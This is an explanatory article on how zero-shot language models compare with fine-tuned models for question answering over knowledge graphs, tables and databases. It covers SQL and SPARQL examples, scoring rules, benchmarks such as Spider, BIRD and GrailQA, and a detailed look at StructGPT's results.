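# Zero-shot language models versus fine-tuned models on knowledge graphs, tables and databases

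## Knowledge graphs, tables and databases, and how answers are scored

Structured data is data in a fixed format that people can search with formal queries. Examples include a sales spreadsheet, a hospital's patient database, and the store of facts behind a search engine's answer box. For a long time, to get an answer from such data, people had to write a query in a formal language, usually SQL, the standard language for databases. Most people cannot write SQL, so researchers have worked since at least the 1990s on systems that accept questions in plain English.

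The usual approach was to collect thousands of example questions with their correct answers or queries and train a model on them. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind products like ChatGPT, can instead answer from a prompt containing a description of the data and the question, with no training on the task. Many papers have measured whether, and by how much, LLMs used this way fall short of the trained systems, and their results vary widely. The variation comes partly from the models and partly from the kind of data, the test questions and the rule for counting an answer as right, so the numbers mean little unless the reader knows how each test was set up.

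### One question in three formats

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *StructGPT*, divide structured data into tables, databases and knowledge graphs. A table is the simplest of these. Each row is a record, and each column is an attribute that every record has. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, use a table of the Summer Olympics, and five of its rows are enough for an example:

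| Year | Nations | City | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 14 | Athens | Greece |
| 1900 | 24 | Paris | France |
| 2004 | 201 | Athens | Greece |
| 2008 | 204 | Beijing | China |
| 2012 | 204 | London | UK |

One of their questions is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" Two rows have Greece in the country column, and the later one gives the answer, 2004. If someone loads the table into a database program under the name `olympics`, one line of SQL does the same work:

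```sql
SELECT MAX(year) FROM olympics WHERE country = 'Greece';
```

`WHERE` keeps the rows that meet a condition, and `MAX` takes the largest year among them.

A relational database holds several tables and the links between them. Its designer would probably not repeat "Greece" on every Greek row, and would move the cities into a table of their own:

```
games                          cities
year   nations   city_id       city_id   city      country
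1896   14        1             1         Athens    Greece
1900   24        2             2         Paris     France
2004   201       1             3         Beijing   China
2008   204       3             4         London    UK
2012   204       4
```

The `city_id` column in `games` is a foreign key, meaning that its values point to rows of another table. The names and types of the tables and columns, together with these links, make up the database's schema. The query now has to follow the link, an operation known as a join:

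```sql
SELECT MAX(games.year)
FROM games JOIN cities ON games.city_id = cities.city_id
WHERE cities.country = 'Greece';
```

The result is again 2004, but writing this query requires knowing that the country and the year are in different tables, and which column connects them. Schema linking, the task of picking the right tables and columns, quickly gets hard as schemas grow.

A knowledge graph does without tables. It stores each fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity (the last slot can also hold a plain value, such as a year):

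```
(games_1896, held_in, Athens)      (games_1896, year, 1896)
(games_2004, held_in, Athens)      (games_2004, year, 2004)
(Athens, located_in, Greece)
```

The standard query language for knowledge graphs is SPARQL. A SPARQL query is a pattern of triples with blanks in it, which start with a question mark, and the database program finds every way to fill the blanks:

```sparql
SELECT ?year WHERE {
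  ?city  :located_in :Greece .
  ?games :held_in    ?city .
  ?games :year       ?year .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?year) LIMIT 1
```

The last line sorts the years from latest to earliest and keeps the first, 2004. Each triple on the path from the question's entity to the answer is a hop, so the Greek question takes three hops in this graph.

Queries on real graphs are more complicated. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) gives the full query for "who voiced meg on family guy?" over Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. The query starts from the character Meg Griffin, whose identifier is `m.035szd`, goes to an unnamed node that represents one run of TV appearances, and then goes to the actor. It also requires that the series be Family Guy and the type of performance be voice. Nobody could guess `m.035szd` from the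 question, so Jiang and colleagues assume that another tool has already matched the names in the question to entities in the graph. Many later studies do the same. The models being compared therefore skip a step that a real application would have to handle.

Knowledge graphs, tables and databases can be converted into one another fairly easily. Pasupat and Liang turn each of their tables into a small graph before querying it, with a node for every row and the column headers as relation names. The practical difference is size. Freebase has more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, according to Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond I.I.D.*, whereas a Wikipedia table often fits on a screen. *Knowledge Base Question Answering*, a 2022 survey, notes that text-to-SQL benchmarks give the model the relevant tables, while all questions on a knowledge graph share one graph, and the model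 has to find the relevant part itself.

### Answering directly or writing a query

There are two routes from a question to an answer, and a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

On the direct route, the prompt contains the data and the model writes the answer. The table or triples first have to be written out as text, a step known as linearisation. Jiang and colleagues turn the first row of the Olympics table into "row 1: (year, 1896), (city, Athens)" and so on, with a separator between rows. The model replies "2004". Any filtering, counting or arithmetic happens inside the model, where nobody can check it, and the data must fit in the prompt.

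On the query route, the model writes SQL or SPARQL, and a database program runs it. Turning a question into SQL is called text-to-SQL. The model may see only the schema and perhaps a few sample values. The program counts and sorts exactly, regardless of the number of rows, but the query must be exactly right. If the model writes `nation` where the column is `country`, the program returns an error. If it filters on `'Hellas'` where the cells contain `Greece`, the result is empty.

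Small tables allow both routes, but large databases mostly require the model to write a query. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average database in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, has 549,000 rows. Researchers use both routes for knowledge graphs, but the direct route requires first fetching a small fragment of the graph to put in the prompt. If the answer is missing from that fragment, a model that relies on it alone cannot find the answer.

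### Scores for answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers, which the field calls gold answers (some of them are wrong, which affects the comparison later on). Several scoring rules are in use, and they can give the same response very different marks. Take another of Pasupat and Liang's questions about the Olympics table, "Which years have the most participating countries?" The gold answer is the set {2008, 2012}. Here are the marks for three possible responses:

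| Response | Hits@1 | F1 | Denotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2008, 2012, 2004 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2008, 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's top-ranked answer is in the gold set. It comes from older knowledge graph systems that scored and ranked every entity. Language models do not produce such a ranking, so each study needs its own way to choose a top answer. Jiang and colleagues look for the model's most confident answer and check doubtful cases by hand. *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming* (2023) describes a system that returns a set of answers, one of which is drawn at random and treated as the top answer. Under that rule, the second response in the table would get its point two times out of three. Hits@1 is a lenient score, because a system gets full credit for giving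 one of twenty correct answers.

F1 takes account of the whole set. If $A$ is the set of answers that the model gave and $G$ the gold set, then

$$P=\frac{|A\cap G|}{|A|},\qquad R=\frac{|A\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the model adds wrong items, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves out right ones. The response "2012" gives one of the two correct answers, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Yih and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then average over questions, so a question with fifty answers counts as much as a question with one.

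Denotation accuracy, the usual score for questions over tables, gives a point only if the response exactly matches the gold set of answers. (A query's denotation is the value it returns.) Fact-checking benchmarks use plain accuracy, the share of statements that the model correctly classifies as true or false. Random guessing gets about half of these right, so 80% on fact-checking is a weaker result than 80% on open questions.

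"Exact match" (EM) means different things in different papers. In *KnowCoder-A1*, which deals with knowledge graphs, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a prediction as an exact match if at least one predicted item is correct, which makes the score close to Hits@1. They point out that Gu and colleagues use EM for a much stricter test, whether the predicted query is equivalent to the gold query. In text-to-SQL, "exact set match" compares two SQL queries clause by clause without running either.

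### Execution accuracy and the wrong queries that pass it

Text-to-SQL studies mostly report execution accuracy. The evaluator runs the model's query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results. With $N$ questions, gold results $V_n$ and predicted results $\hat V_n$, Li and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{EX}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat V_n=V_n\right].$$

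For the Greek question, the gold query returns 2004. A model that writes the join in the opposite order, or sorts the years and keeps the first, also gets 2004 and scores a point, as it should. So does a model that writes this:

```sql
SELECT MAX(games.year)
FROM games JOIN cities ON games.city_id = cities.city_id
WHERE cities.city = 'Athens';
```

The query is wrong because it finds the last Games in Athens, and the question was about Greece. It passes because Athens is the only Greek host city in this database. If the database also had a row for later Games in Thessaloniki, the two queries would return different answers. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) acknowledged the same weakness in *Seq2SQL*, which introduced the WikiSQL benchmark, so they also reported how often the predicted query matched the gold query as text. That score rejects a correct query that lists its conditions in a different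 order.

Pasupat and Liang found that the problem gets worse as queries get more complex. When the answer is a small number such as 2, many senseless ways of counting rows happen to give 2.

A better check is to run both queries on several databases. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) make an average of 94 near-copies of each gold query, each with one small change, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, replacing 34 with 33, or dropping a condition. They then fill databases with random contents and keep a small set in which the gold query and its altered copies give different results. A predicted query counts as correct only if it agrees with the gold query on every database in the set. A single database left 5% of the altered copies undetected, while 1,000 random databases left less than 1%. The same study found that the clause-by-clause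 comparison then used as the official score of Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, rejected correct queries at a rate of 2.5% on average over 21 submitted systems, and 8.1% in the worst case.

Execution accuracy also rejects some acceptable queries. If the gold query returns only the year, a query that returns the year and the city fails, although a user would be happy with it. Ties cause trouble too. If 2008 and 2012 tie for the most nations, a query for the year with the most nations might return either year or both, depending on how it is written. BIRD's maintainers state on the project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that since July 2023 they have accepted queries with or without the tied results. A model can't tell from the question which version the gold query uses, but a model trained on thousands of examples from the same benchmark may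 have learned which one the benchmark usually uses.

### The benchmarks

Eleven benchmarks account for most of the published comparisons.

| Benchmark | Data | Size | What a question takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Freebase | 4,737 questions | Up to 2 hops, sometimes with extra conditions |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 34,689 questions | Up to 4 hops; combined conditions, some superlatives and comparisons |
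| MetaQA | Movie knowledge graph | Over 400,000 questions | 1, 2 or 3 hops, in separate subsets |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 64,331 questions | Up to 4 relations, sometimes with a count, comparison or superlative |
| WikiSQL | Single Wikipedia tables | 80,654 questions, 24,241 tables | Filter rows, then return or summarise one column |
| WikiTableQuestions | Single Wikipedia tables | 22,033 questions, 2,108 tables | Sorting, counting, arithmetic, reference to neighbouring rows |
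| TabFact | Single Wikipedia tables | About 118,000 statements, 16,000 tables | Judge whether a statement agrees with the table |
| HiTab | Tables with nested headers, mostly from statistical reports | About 10,700 questions, 3,600 tables | Read several levels of headers; often arithmetic |
| Spider | Databases with about 5 tables each | 10,181 questions, 200 databases | Write SQL with joins and nested queries |
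| BIRD | Databases with about 7 tables each, 33.4 GB in all | 12,751 questions, 95 databases | Write SQL over messy values, with outside knowledge |
| Spider 2.0 | Company-scale databases, many in cloud systems | 632 tasks | Long queries over schemas that can exceed 1,000 columns |

Where a benchmark's questions come from matters as much as how many it has. WebQSP is drawn from WebQuestions, a set of real queries from Google's suggestion service, 84% of them simple, according to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020). Yih and colleagues wrote SPARQL for the questions that Freebase could answer and dropped the rest. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) built ComplexWebQuestions from WebQSP. A program added a condition to an existing query, such as requiring Erwin Stoff as producer in a query for Robert Pattinson's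 films, and paid crowd workers phrased the result naturally. Talmor and Berant concede that this makes the mix of questions artificial. The WikiSQL questions also started as random queries that workers reworded. For WikiTableQuestions, workers looked at a table and wrote trivia questions about it, and only 13.5% of a sample of 200 were simple lookups.

GrailQA tests how well a trained model handles questions unlike those in its training set. Its test questions fall into three levels: "i.i.d." questions resemble the training questions, "compositional" questions combine relations seen in training in new ways, and "zero-shot" questions involve relations or whole subject areas that never occur in training. Papers on GrailQA often also use "zero-shot" in its other sense, to describe a model that gets no worked examples of the task.

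BIRD was a reaction to benchmarks with tidy, nearly empty databases. In one example from Li and colleagues, salaries are stored as text with "US$" and commas, which a query must remove before computing an average. Many questions also depend on facts missing from the schema, such as that only accounts of type "OWNER" are eligible for loans. BIRD supplies these facts as written hints, and scores with and without the hints are not comparable.

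The fewer questions a test set has, the larger a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. Spider's public development set, on which most studies report, has 1,034 questions, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. The 3-hop part of MetaQA has 14,274 test questions, according to *ReaRev* (2022), which brings the margin under one point. Some recent studies use only a sample of the questions to reduce computation. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored their GrailQA runs on 600 questions, where the margin is more than three points.

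## What "zero-shot" and "fine-tuned baseline" mean in these comparisons

A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of the task, such as questions paired with SQL queries, which changed its weights (the numbers inside the model). An untuned model has had no such training. The gap is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the untuned model's accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the untuned model did better. Two studies can use the same benchmark and scoring method and still find different gaps, because their models had been given different information before the test.

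The usual names for ways of using a model without changing its weights come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples of the task. A zero-shot prompt contains only a plain-language instruction and, for structured data, the question and some description of the data.

Walter and Bast (2025), in *GRASP*, sort methods for answering knowledge graph questions into three groups, which work equally well for tables and databases. Fine-tuned methods train on the benchmark. Few-shot methods don't change the model's weights but put material from the benchmark, mostly solved questions, into the prompt. Zero-shot methods do neither. The few-shot group varies widely. Walter and Bast count 100 examples for one system and 1,000 for another, and a system that can draw on 1,000 solved questions is closer to a trained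 model than the label "few-shot" suggests.

### Where the definition gets hard to apply

GRASP is an agent, a model that works in several steps and calls tools before it answers. It can run trial SPARQL queries, list triples, and search for entities and relations by name. Walter and Bast's rules for a zero-shot system forbid training data and fine-tuning on the graph but allow prebuilt search indices. This seems sensible, since an index holds facts about the graph and nothing about the benchmark's questions. Still, a zero-shot score means little without a list of the tools the model could use. On ComplexWebQuestions, one model's F1 was 6.5 with query execution alone and 29.9 with search.

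A method that samples many candidates and votes among them is still zero-shot, because it uses no gold answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *C3*, had ChatGPT write 20 queries for each Spider question, ran them, discarded those that failed, grouped the rest by result and took a query from the largest group. Without the vote, accuracy on Spider's development set fell from 81.8% to 80.5%. Voting can also be used with fine-tuned models. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, reports that it raised the score of a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model from Databricks from 73.56% to 75.68% on BIRD's test set. The benefit is not reliable, however. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, found that voting among five queries changed an untuned model's BIRD score by only about a tenth of a point and used five times as many tokens.

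C3's zero-shot label is more doubtful, for another reason. Dong and colleagues studied ChatGPT's mistakes and found that it often returned an extra column, such as a count that the question needed only for sorting. Such a query is marked wrong under execution accuracy. So they added a tip to the prompt, with a template labelled "Gold SQL" that leaves the count out, and a second tip against `LEFT JOIN`, `IN` and `OR`. They call the method zero-shot, and the templates do use letters in place of real tables and columns. But the tips bring Spider's conventions into the prompt, and somebody had to look at gold queries to write them. Without the tips, accuracy was 80.3%. "Few-shot with two schematic examples" would be a fairer label.

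Choosing among prompts by their scores has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, ran Codex, an OpenAI model for code, zero-shot on Spider's development set with the database written out in several ways. Prompts with three sample values per column scored 71.9% when the values appeared as `INSERT` statements and 75.7% when they were listed by column. Chang and Fosler-Lussier report every version, but reporting only the best would mean using 1,034 gold answers to pick a prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured the gain from such a choice on a fact-completion benchmark. Across nine models, prompts chosen by accuracy on held-out labelled examples beat prompts chosen with only five examples by 5 to 7 points on average. They argue that a method tuned this way should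 be compared with a supervised model trained on the same total amount of labelled data.

BIRD's hints are another kind of help. Experts record each hint alongside the gold query and correct it if the question and hint together are not enough to produce that query, so the hint is fitted to the answer. Li and colleagues found that hints raised GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy on the test set from 34.88% to 54.89%, and that of T5-3B, a small model fine-tuned on BIRD, from 11.17% to 24.05%. GPT-4's lead therefore grew from 23.7 to 30.8 points. *SEED* (2025) argues that, apart from formulas for calculations, most of the information in the hints is already in the schema, the description files and the stored values. A model with time to read the database could work out much of it unaided. "Zero-shot with hints" is still zero-shot, but it tests a model that has expert help.

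It is harder to say whether a general-purpose model is untuned at all. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a model that its developers tuned on more than 60 public datasets and still called zero-shot. They justified the label by leaving all datasets of a task type, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, out of the tuning before testing on that type. By this rule, a chat model whose developers trained it on Spider's public training set would not be zero-shot on Spider or on BIRD, which has the same task type. Outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on. Beskorovainyi concedes that the Qwen and Llama models in the study may have been trained on BIRD questions, and that a search for copied gold queries cannot rule this out. In practice, "untuned" means that the people who ran the comparison did no tuning.

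### What the fine-tuned model trained on

The traditional baseline is a supervised model trained on a benchmark's whole training set, which has 44,337 questions in GrailQA. The model learns to produce the gold query for each question.

The choice of baseline can determine a study's main conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained KnowCoder-A1, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,563 GrailQA questions. Its F1 of 80.5 was higher than that of the other trained agents, which Chen and colleagues consider the most direct comparison, but lower than the 81.9 of TIARA, which used the full training set. That difference is well within the sampling error of their 600 test questions, so KnowCoder-A1 roughly matched the full-data baseline with a twelfth of the data.

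KnowCoder-A1 got there by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs gold answers but not gold queries. The model makes several attempts at the same training question, a program checks each result, and correct results earn a reward. Chen and colleagues use a method called GRPO, as do the developers of *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025), a text-to-SQL model from the data company Snowflake. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. If $N$ attempts earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

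$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}.$$

Suppose one of four attempts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right attempt gets a signal of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each, so training makes the right one more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem for a weak model on hard questions. Chen and colleagues dealt with it by giving partial credit and starting with a round of ordinary supervised training.

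That first round used synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program or another model produced. Chen and colleagues prompted large models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to solve training questions step by step, and kept the solutions that reached a correct answer. So when KnowCoder-A1 beats a large prompted model, part of its advantage comes from what it learned from other large prompted models.

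A fine-tuned model's training data can come from several sources. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 is based on OmniSQL, an open model already fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, and was trained further on BIRD's training set, Spider's training and development sets, and synthetic questions. Spider's development set is therefore not a fair test of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, although most studies of untuned models report results on it. The Databricks model is a cleaner baseline because its fine-tuning used only BIRD's training set.

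### Three subtractions with the same name

Studies subtract quite different things and call the result the gap.

Testing the same model before and after tuning is the only design that isolates the effect of training. Chen and colleagues' model had an F1 of 63.1 on GrailQA before its reinforcement learning stage and 80.5 after it. This comparison isolates the effect of that stage, but not of tuning as a whole, because the model had already been through a round of supervised training.

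Pairs of zero-shot and fine-tuned scores that isolate the effect of tuning are rarer than they look. On BIRD's development set, Beskorovainyi got 54.9% from an untuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and the Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 paper reports 70.5% for its tuned model of the same size. Part of the 15.6-point gap comes from Beskorovainyi's prompt, which listed only table and column names. Leaving out types, keys and sample values lowers the score. Even an identical prompt can favour the tuned model if that model was trained on the same prompt format, as Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 was. Comparing a model before and after tuning also can't show whether a stronger untuned model would make the training unnecessary.

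Many studies instead compare a large untuned model with a small tuned one. Li and colleagues found that a tuned T5-3B scored 30.8 points below GPT-4 on BIRD. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on ComplexWebQuestions, where their tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 68.3 and an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, with solved examples in its prompt, reached 49.1. These comparisons help someone choose between two existing systems, but they can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the models also differ in size, age and general training. The 30.8-point gap doesn't show how GPT-4 would have scored if it had been tuned on BIRD, which might have raised its score a good deal.

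The third design compares a whole pipeline with a single model. C3 prompts ChatGPT for ten shortlists of tables, then for ten shortlists of columns for each table kept, and finally for its 20 queries. On Spider's development set, one plain zero-shot prompt to ChatGPT scored 72.3% and the full pipeline scored 81.8%. RESDSQL, the best fine-tuned system that Dong and colleagues list, scored 84.1%. The same untuned model therefore trailed RESDSQL by 11.8 points with the plain prompt and by 2.3 points with the pipeline. On Spider's hidden test set, C3 led by 2.4 points, with 82.3% to RESDSQL's 79.9%. This kind of comparison shows how well a team can do without training data, but measuring what each part of the pipeline contributes requires removing the parts one at a time, as Dong and colleagues did.

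Differences of a point or less between pipelines are not very reliable. When Beskorovainyi sent the same prompts to the same models a second time, up to 3.7% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### How far the test is from the training data

A fine-tuned model's score also depends on how closely the test questions resemble its fine-tuning data. An untuned model has no such data, so the choice of test questions can widen or narrow the gap between the two models.

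Spider and BIRD test fine-tuned models on databases left out of training. Spider has 146 databases for training, 20 for development and 34 for testing. BIRD has 69, 11 and 15, and Li and colleagues put together the 15 test databases separately to prevent leaks. Training can therefore teach the model SQL and how the benchmark phrases questions and queries, but not what a particular column in a test database contains.

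A company with one database of its own is in a different position because it could collect examples on that database. Chang and Fosler-Lussier simulated this by adding other solved questions about the same database to the prompt, leaving out any with the same query template. Accuracy kept rising as the number of examples increased from one to sixteen. With sixteen, Codex no longer benefited from a list of the foreign keys, which had raised its zero-shot accuracy by 1.3 points, so it had probably learned the joins from the examples. Gaps on Spider and BIRD are weak evidence about this situation.

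Knowledge graph benchmarks usually have one graph for both training and testing. What can be new is the schema items in a question, which are its relations, its classes (types of entity, such as "theater") and functions such as counting. Let $S$ be the set of all schema items, $S_{\text{train}}$ those that occur in any training question, and $S_q$ those that question $q$ needs. With these sets, Gu and colleagues give GrailQA's three levels exact definitions:

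- i.i.d. (short for "independent and identically distributed"): $S_q\subset S_{\text{train}}$, and the test questions are a random sample from the same source as the training questions.
- compositional: $S_q\subset S_{\text{train}}$, but no training question has the same logical form, that is, the same query structure.
- zero-shot: at least one item of $S_q$ is outside $S_{\text{train}}$.

GrailQA's test set is 25% i.i.d., 25% compositional and 50% zero-shot questions, and the zero-shot questions come from ten subject areas that are absent from the training set. WebQSP is an i.i.d. benchmark. *FC-KBQA* (2023) finds that 576 of the 3,519 test questions in ComplexWebQuestions, about 16%, need relations or classes that do not appear in its training set.

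GrailQA's "zero-shot" score has nothing to do with the prompt, so even a model fine-tuned on all 44,337 training questions gets one. A sentence such as "the model reaches 80% zero-shot on GrailQA" is therefore ambiguous.

The levels are useful because they show how much a trained system depends on familiar material. Gu and colleagues trained one query-writing model with BERT, a pretrained language model, and again with older, fixed word vectors in its place. On i.i.d. questions the F1 scores were close, 53.9 and 51.6. On zero-shot questions they were 29.3 and 3.1, so almost all of the ability to handle unseen relations came from BERT's general pretraining. Chen and colleagues collect F1 scores for later systems:

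| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA, fine-tuned on the full training set | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| RnG-KBQA, fine-tuned on the full training set | 89.0 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| ARG-KBQA, prompted GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.5 | 41.8 | 52.1 |
| KB-BINDER, prompted Codex | 43.3 | 36.6 | 44.0 |

All four systems do worst on compositional questions, including the two that were not fine-tuned, so these questions are probably harder in general. The fine-tuned systems score 10 to 14 points lower on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, while the prompted systems score no lower. The gap between TIARA and ARG-KBQA shrinks from 39.7 points on i.i.d. questions, which resemble the training set, to 28.6 on zero-shot questions, which involve unfamiliar relations.

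## StructGPT, a 2023 test on all three kinds of data

Most studies of the gap cover one kind of data with their own models and prompts, so it is hard to tell whether graphs, tables or databases give untuned models the most trouble. StructGPT tests ChatGPT on all three, using one general method on ten test sets, and compares its scores with those of models trained on full training sets. Jiang and colleagues released a first version in May 2023 and presented the work that December at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

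At the time, ChatGPT accepted at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt. Freebase was too large to fit, and a long table might be as well. StructGPT therefore shows ChatGPT a small part of the data at a time and lets it choose what to keep.

### Seven functions and a loop

Jiang and colleagues wrote seven functions that fetch pieces of the data, which they call interfaces:

| Data | Function | What it returns |
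|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | `Extract_Neighbor_Relations` | Names of all relations attached to an entity |
| Knowledge graph | `Extract_Triples` | Triples that start from an entity and use the chosen relations |
| Table | `Extract_Column_Name` | All column names |
| Table | `Extract_Columns` | Contents of the chosen columns |
| Table | `Extract_SubTable` | Only the chosen rows and columns |
| Database | `Extract_Table&Column_Name` | Names of all tables and their columns |
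| Database | `Extract_Tables_Information` | Columns and foreign keys of the chosen tables |

In each turn of the loop, the program calls a function, linearises the result into text, and puts the text into a prompt. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT then either picks the items that matter for the question or writes the answer (or the SQL, if the data is a database).

The knowledge graph example is a question about the schooling of the novelist Harper Lee. The program starts from her entity in the graph and fetches the names of the relations attached to it, which include birthplace, residence and education. It prompts ChatGPT to pick one relevant relation, and ChatGPT picks education. The program then fetches her education triples and prompts ChatGPT to name one answer entity. ChatGPT replies "Monroe County High School". If ChatGPT had picked residence instead of education, the program would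 never have fetched the triple containing the school.

Longer questions take more turns. In outline, the procedure for a graph is:

```
entities = the entity named in the question
repeat:
    relations = all relations attached to entities
    ChatGPT picks the relevant relations
    triples = triples from entities with those relations
    ChatGPT picks the relevant triples
    if ChatGPT judges that these are enough: answer
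    entities = the far ends of the picked triples
```

With a table, ChatGPT first receives only the column names. In the example, it picks "District" and "Incumbent", reads those two columns, picks row 8, and answers "19th" from the resulting small table. With a database, it receives the names of all tables and columns, picks the tables `Dogs` and `Breeds`, receives their columns and foreign keys, and writes the query.

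ChatGPT has less freedom in StructGPT than in an agent such as GRASP. The program fixes the order of the function calls, and ChatGPT selects only what to keep and, on a graph, when to stop. It can't return to a relation it passed over. On databases, ChatGPT never sees stored values or runs trial queries, so it can't detect when its SQL returns nothing.

### The scores

The table compares the scores of the ChatGPT version that Jiang and colleagues label "June" with those of the best fine-tuned model they list. "Direct" means one prompt without the loop. Scores are Hits@1 for the knowledge graph benchmarks, denotation accuracy for WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, accuracy for TabFact, and execution accuracy for Spider and its two variants. The last column is the gap between the fine-tuned model and zero-shot StructGPT.

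| Benchmark | ChatGPT, direct | StructGPT, zero-shot | Best fine-tuned model listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.2 | 72.6 | 75.1 (UniKGQA) | 2.5 |
| MetaQA, 1 hop | 61.9 | 94.2 | 97.5 (UniKGQA, EmbedKGQA) | 3.3 |
| MetaQA, 2 hops | 31.0 | 93.9 | 99.9 (NSM) | 6.0 |
| MetaQA, 3 hops | 43.2 | 80.2 | 99.1 (UniKGQA) | 18.9 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 43.3 | 48.4 | 57.5 (TAPEX) | 9.1 |
| WikiSQL | 51.6 | 54.4 | 89.5 (TAPEX) | 35.1 |
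| TabFact | 82.9 | 87.1 | 84.2 (TAPEX) | −2.9 |
| Spider | 70.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 (RESDSQL) | 9.3 |
| Spider-SYN | 58.6 | 62.0 | 76.9 (RESDSQL) | 14.9 |
| Spider-Realistic | 63.4 | 67.9 | 81.9 (RESDSQL) | 14.0 |

The two Spider variants make it harder to match a question to the schema. Spider-SYN replaces words in the questions with synonyms, and Spider-Realistic removes explicit mentions of column names. RESDSQL lost less accuracy on them than StructGPT did, which widened its lead.

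In the abstract of the first version, Jiang and colleagues claim "comparable performance" with the fully trained baselines. That is fair for TabFact, where StructGPT beat TAPEX, and for WebQSP, where the 2.5-point difference is about the size of the sampling error on 1,639 test questions. It is not fair for most of the other results. On WikiSQL, StructGPT scored 18 points below even MAPO, a system from 2018. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to all the trained systems, including the older ones, because StructGPT beat four of the five on WebQSP and two of the five on Spider. In the abstract published at EMNLP, Jiang and colleagues omit the phrase and claim only that StructGPT greatly improves the performance of language models.

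Few-shot prompting, which adds a few solved examples, raised StructGPT's WikiSQL score by 11.2 points, from 54.4 to 65.6. That is four times the 2.8 points that the loop had added to direct prompting, but it still left StructGPT 23.9 points behind the fine-tuned model. On 3-hop MetaQA the score rose from 80.2 to 87.0, leaving a gap of 12.1. On WebQSP it fell from 72.6 to 69.6, perhaps because a few examples can't cover thousands of relations and may steer the model towards the wrong ones. The WikiSQL result suggests that much of what ChatGPT lacked there was knowledge of the benchmark's conventions for reading and answering questions, which a few examples can partly supply.

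The ChatGPT version mattered about as much as the method. Jiang and colleagues repeated three benchmarks with the August 2023 version:

| Benchmark | Direct, June | StructGPT, June | Direct, August | StructGPT, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.2 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 75.3 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 43.3 | 48.4 | 41.1 | 50.4 |
| Spider | 70.1 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |

On Spider, the newer ChatGPT with a direct prompt did slightly better than the older one inside the loop, and the gain from the loop fell from 4.7 points to 1.9. On WebQSP, the August version matched the 75.1 listed for UniKGQA. In the notes to their code, Jiang and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's randomness is hard to control, so a rerun may give slightly different scores.

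### Problems with the list of trained models

The table above omits DATER, which Jiang and colleagues place among the trained models, with 65.9 on WikiTableQuestions and 93.0 on TabFact, the highest score on both. However, *Large Language Models are Versatile Decomposers* (Ye, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes DATER as a way of prompting Codex. Codex first picks the relevant rows and columns, then uses SQL to help split the question into smaller ones, and finally answers from the reduced table. The final prompt contains two solved examples for WikiTableQuestions and four for TabFact. Nobody trained Codex on either benchmark, so the 65.9 is a few-shot score. *ProgramTab* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists DATER under work without training.

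The 93.0 on TabFact, however, came from PASTA, a model fine-tuned for checking statements against tables, after Ye and colleagues gave it DATER's reduced tables and smaller questions. PASTA alone scored 90.8, and DATER with Codex alone scored 85.6. So one DATER row in the StructGPT list combines a few-shot score with the score of a fine-tuned model that used a prompted model's output.

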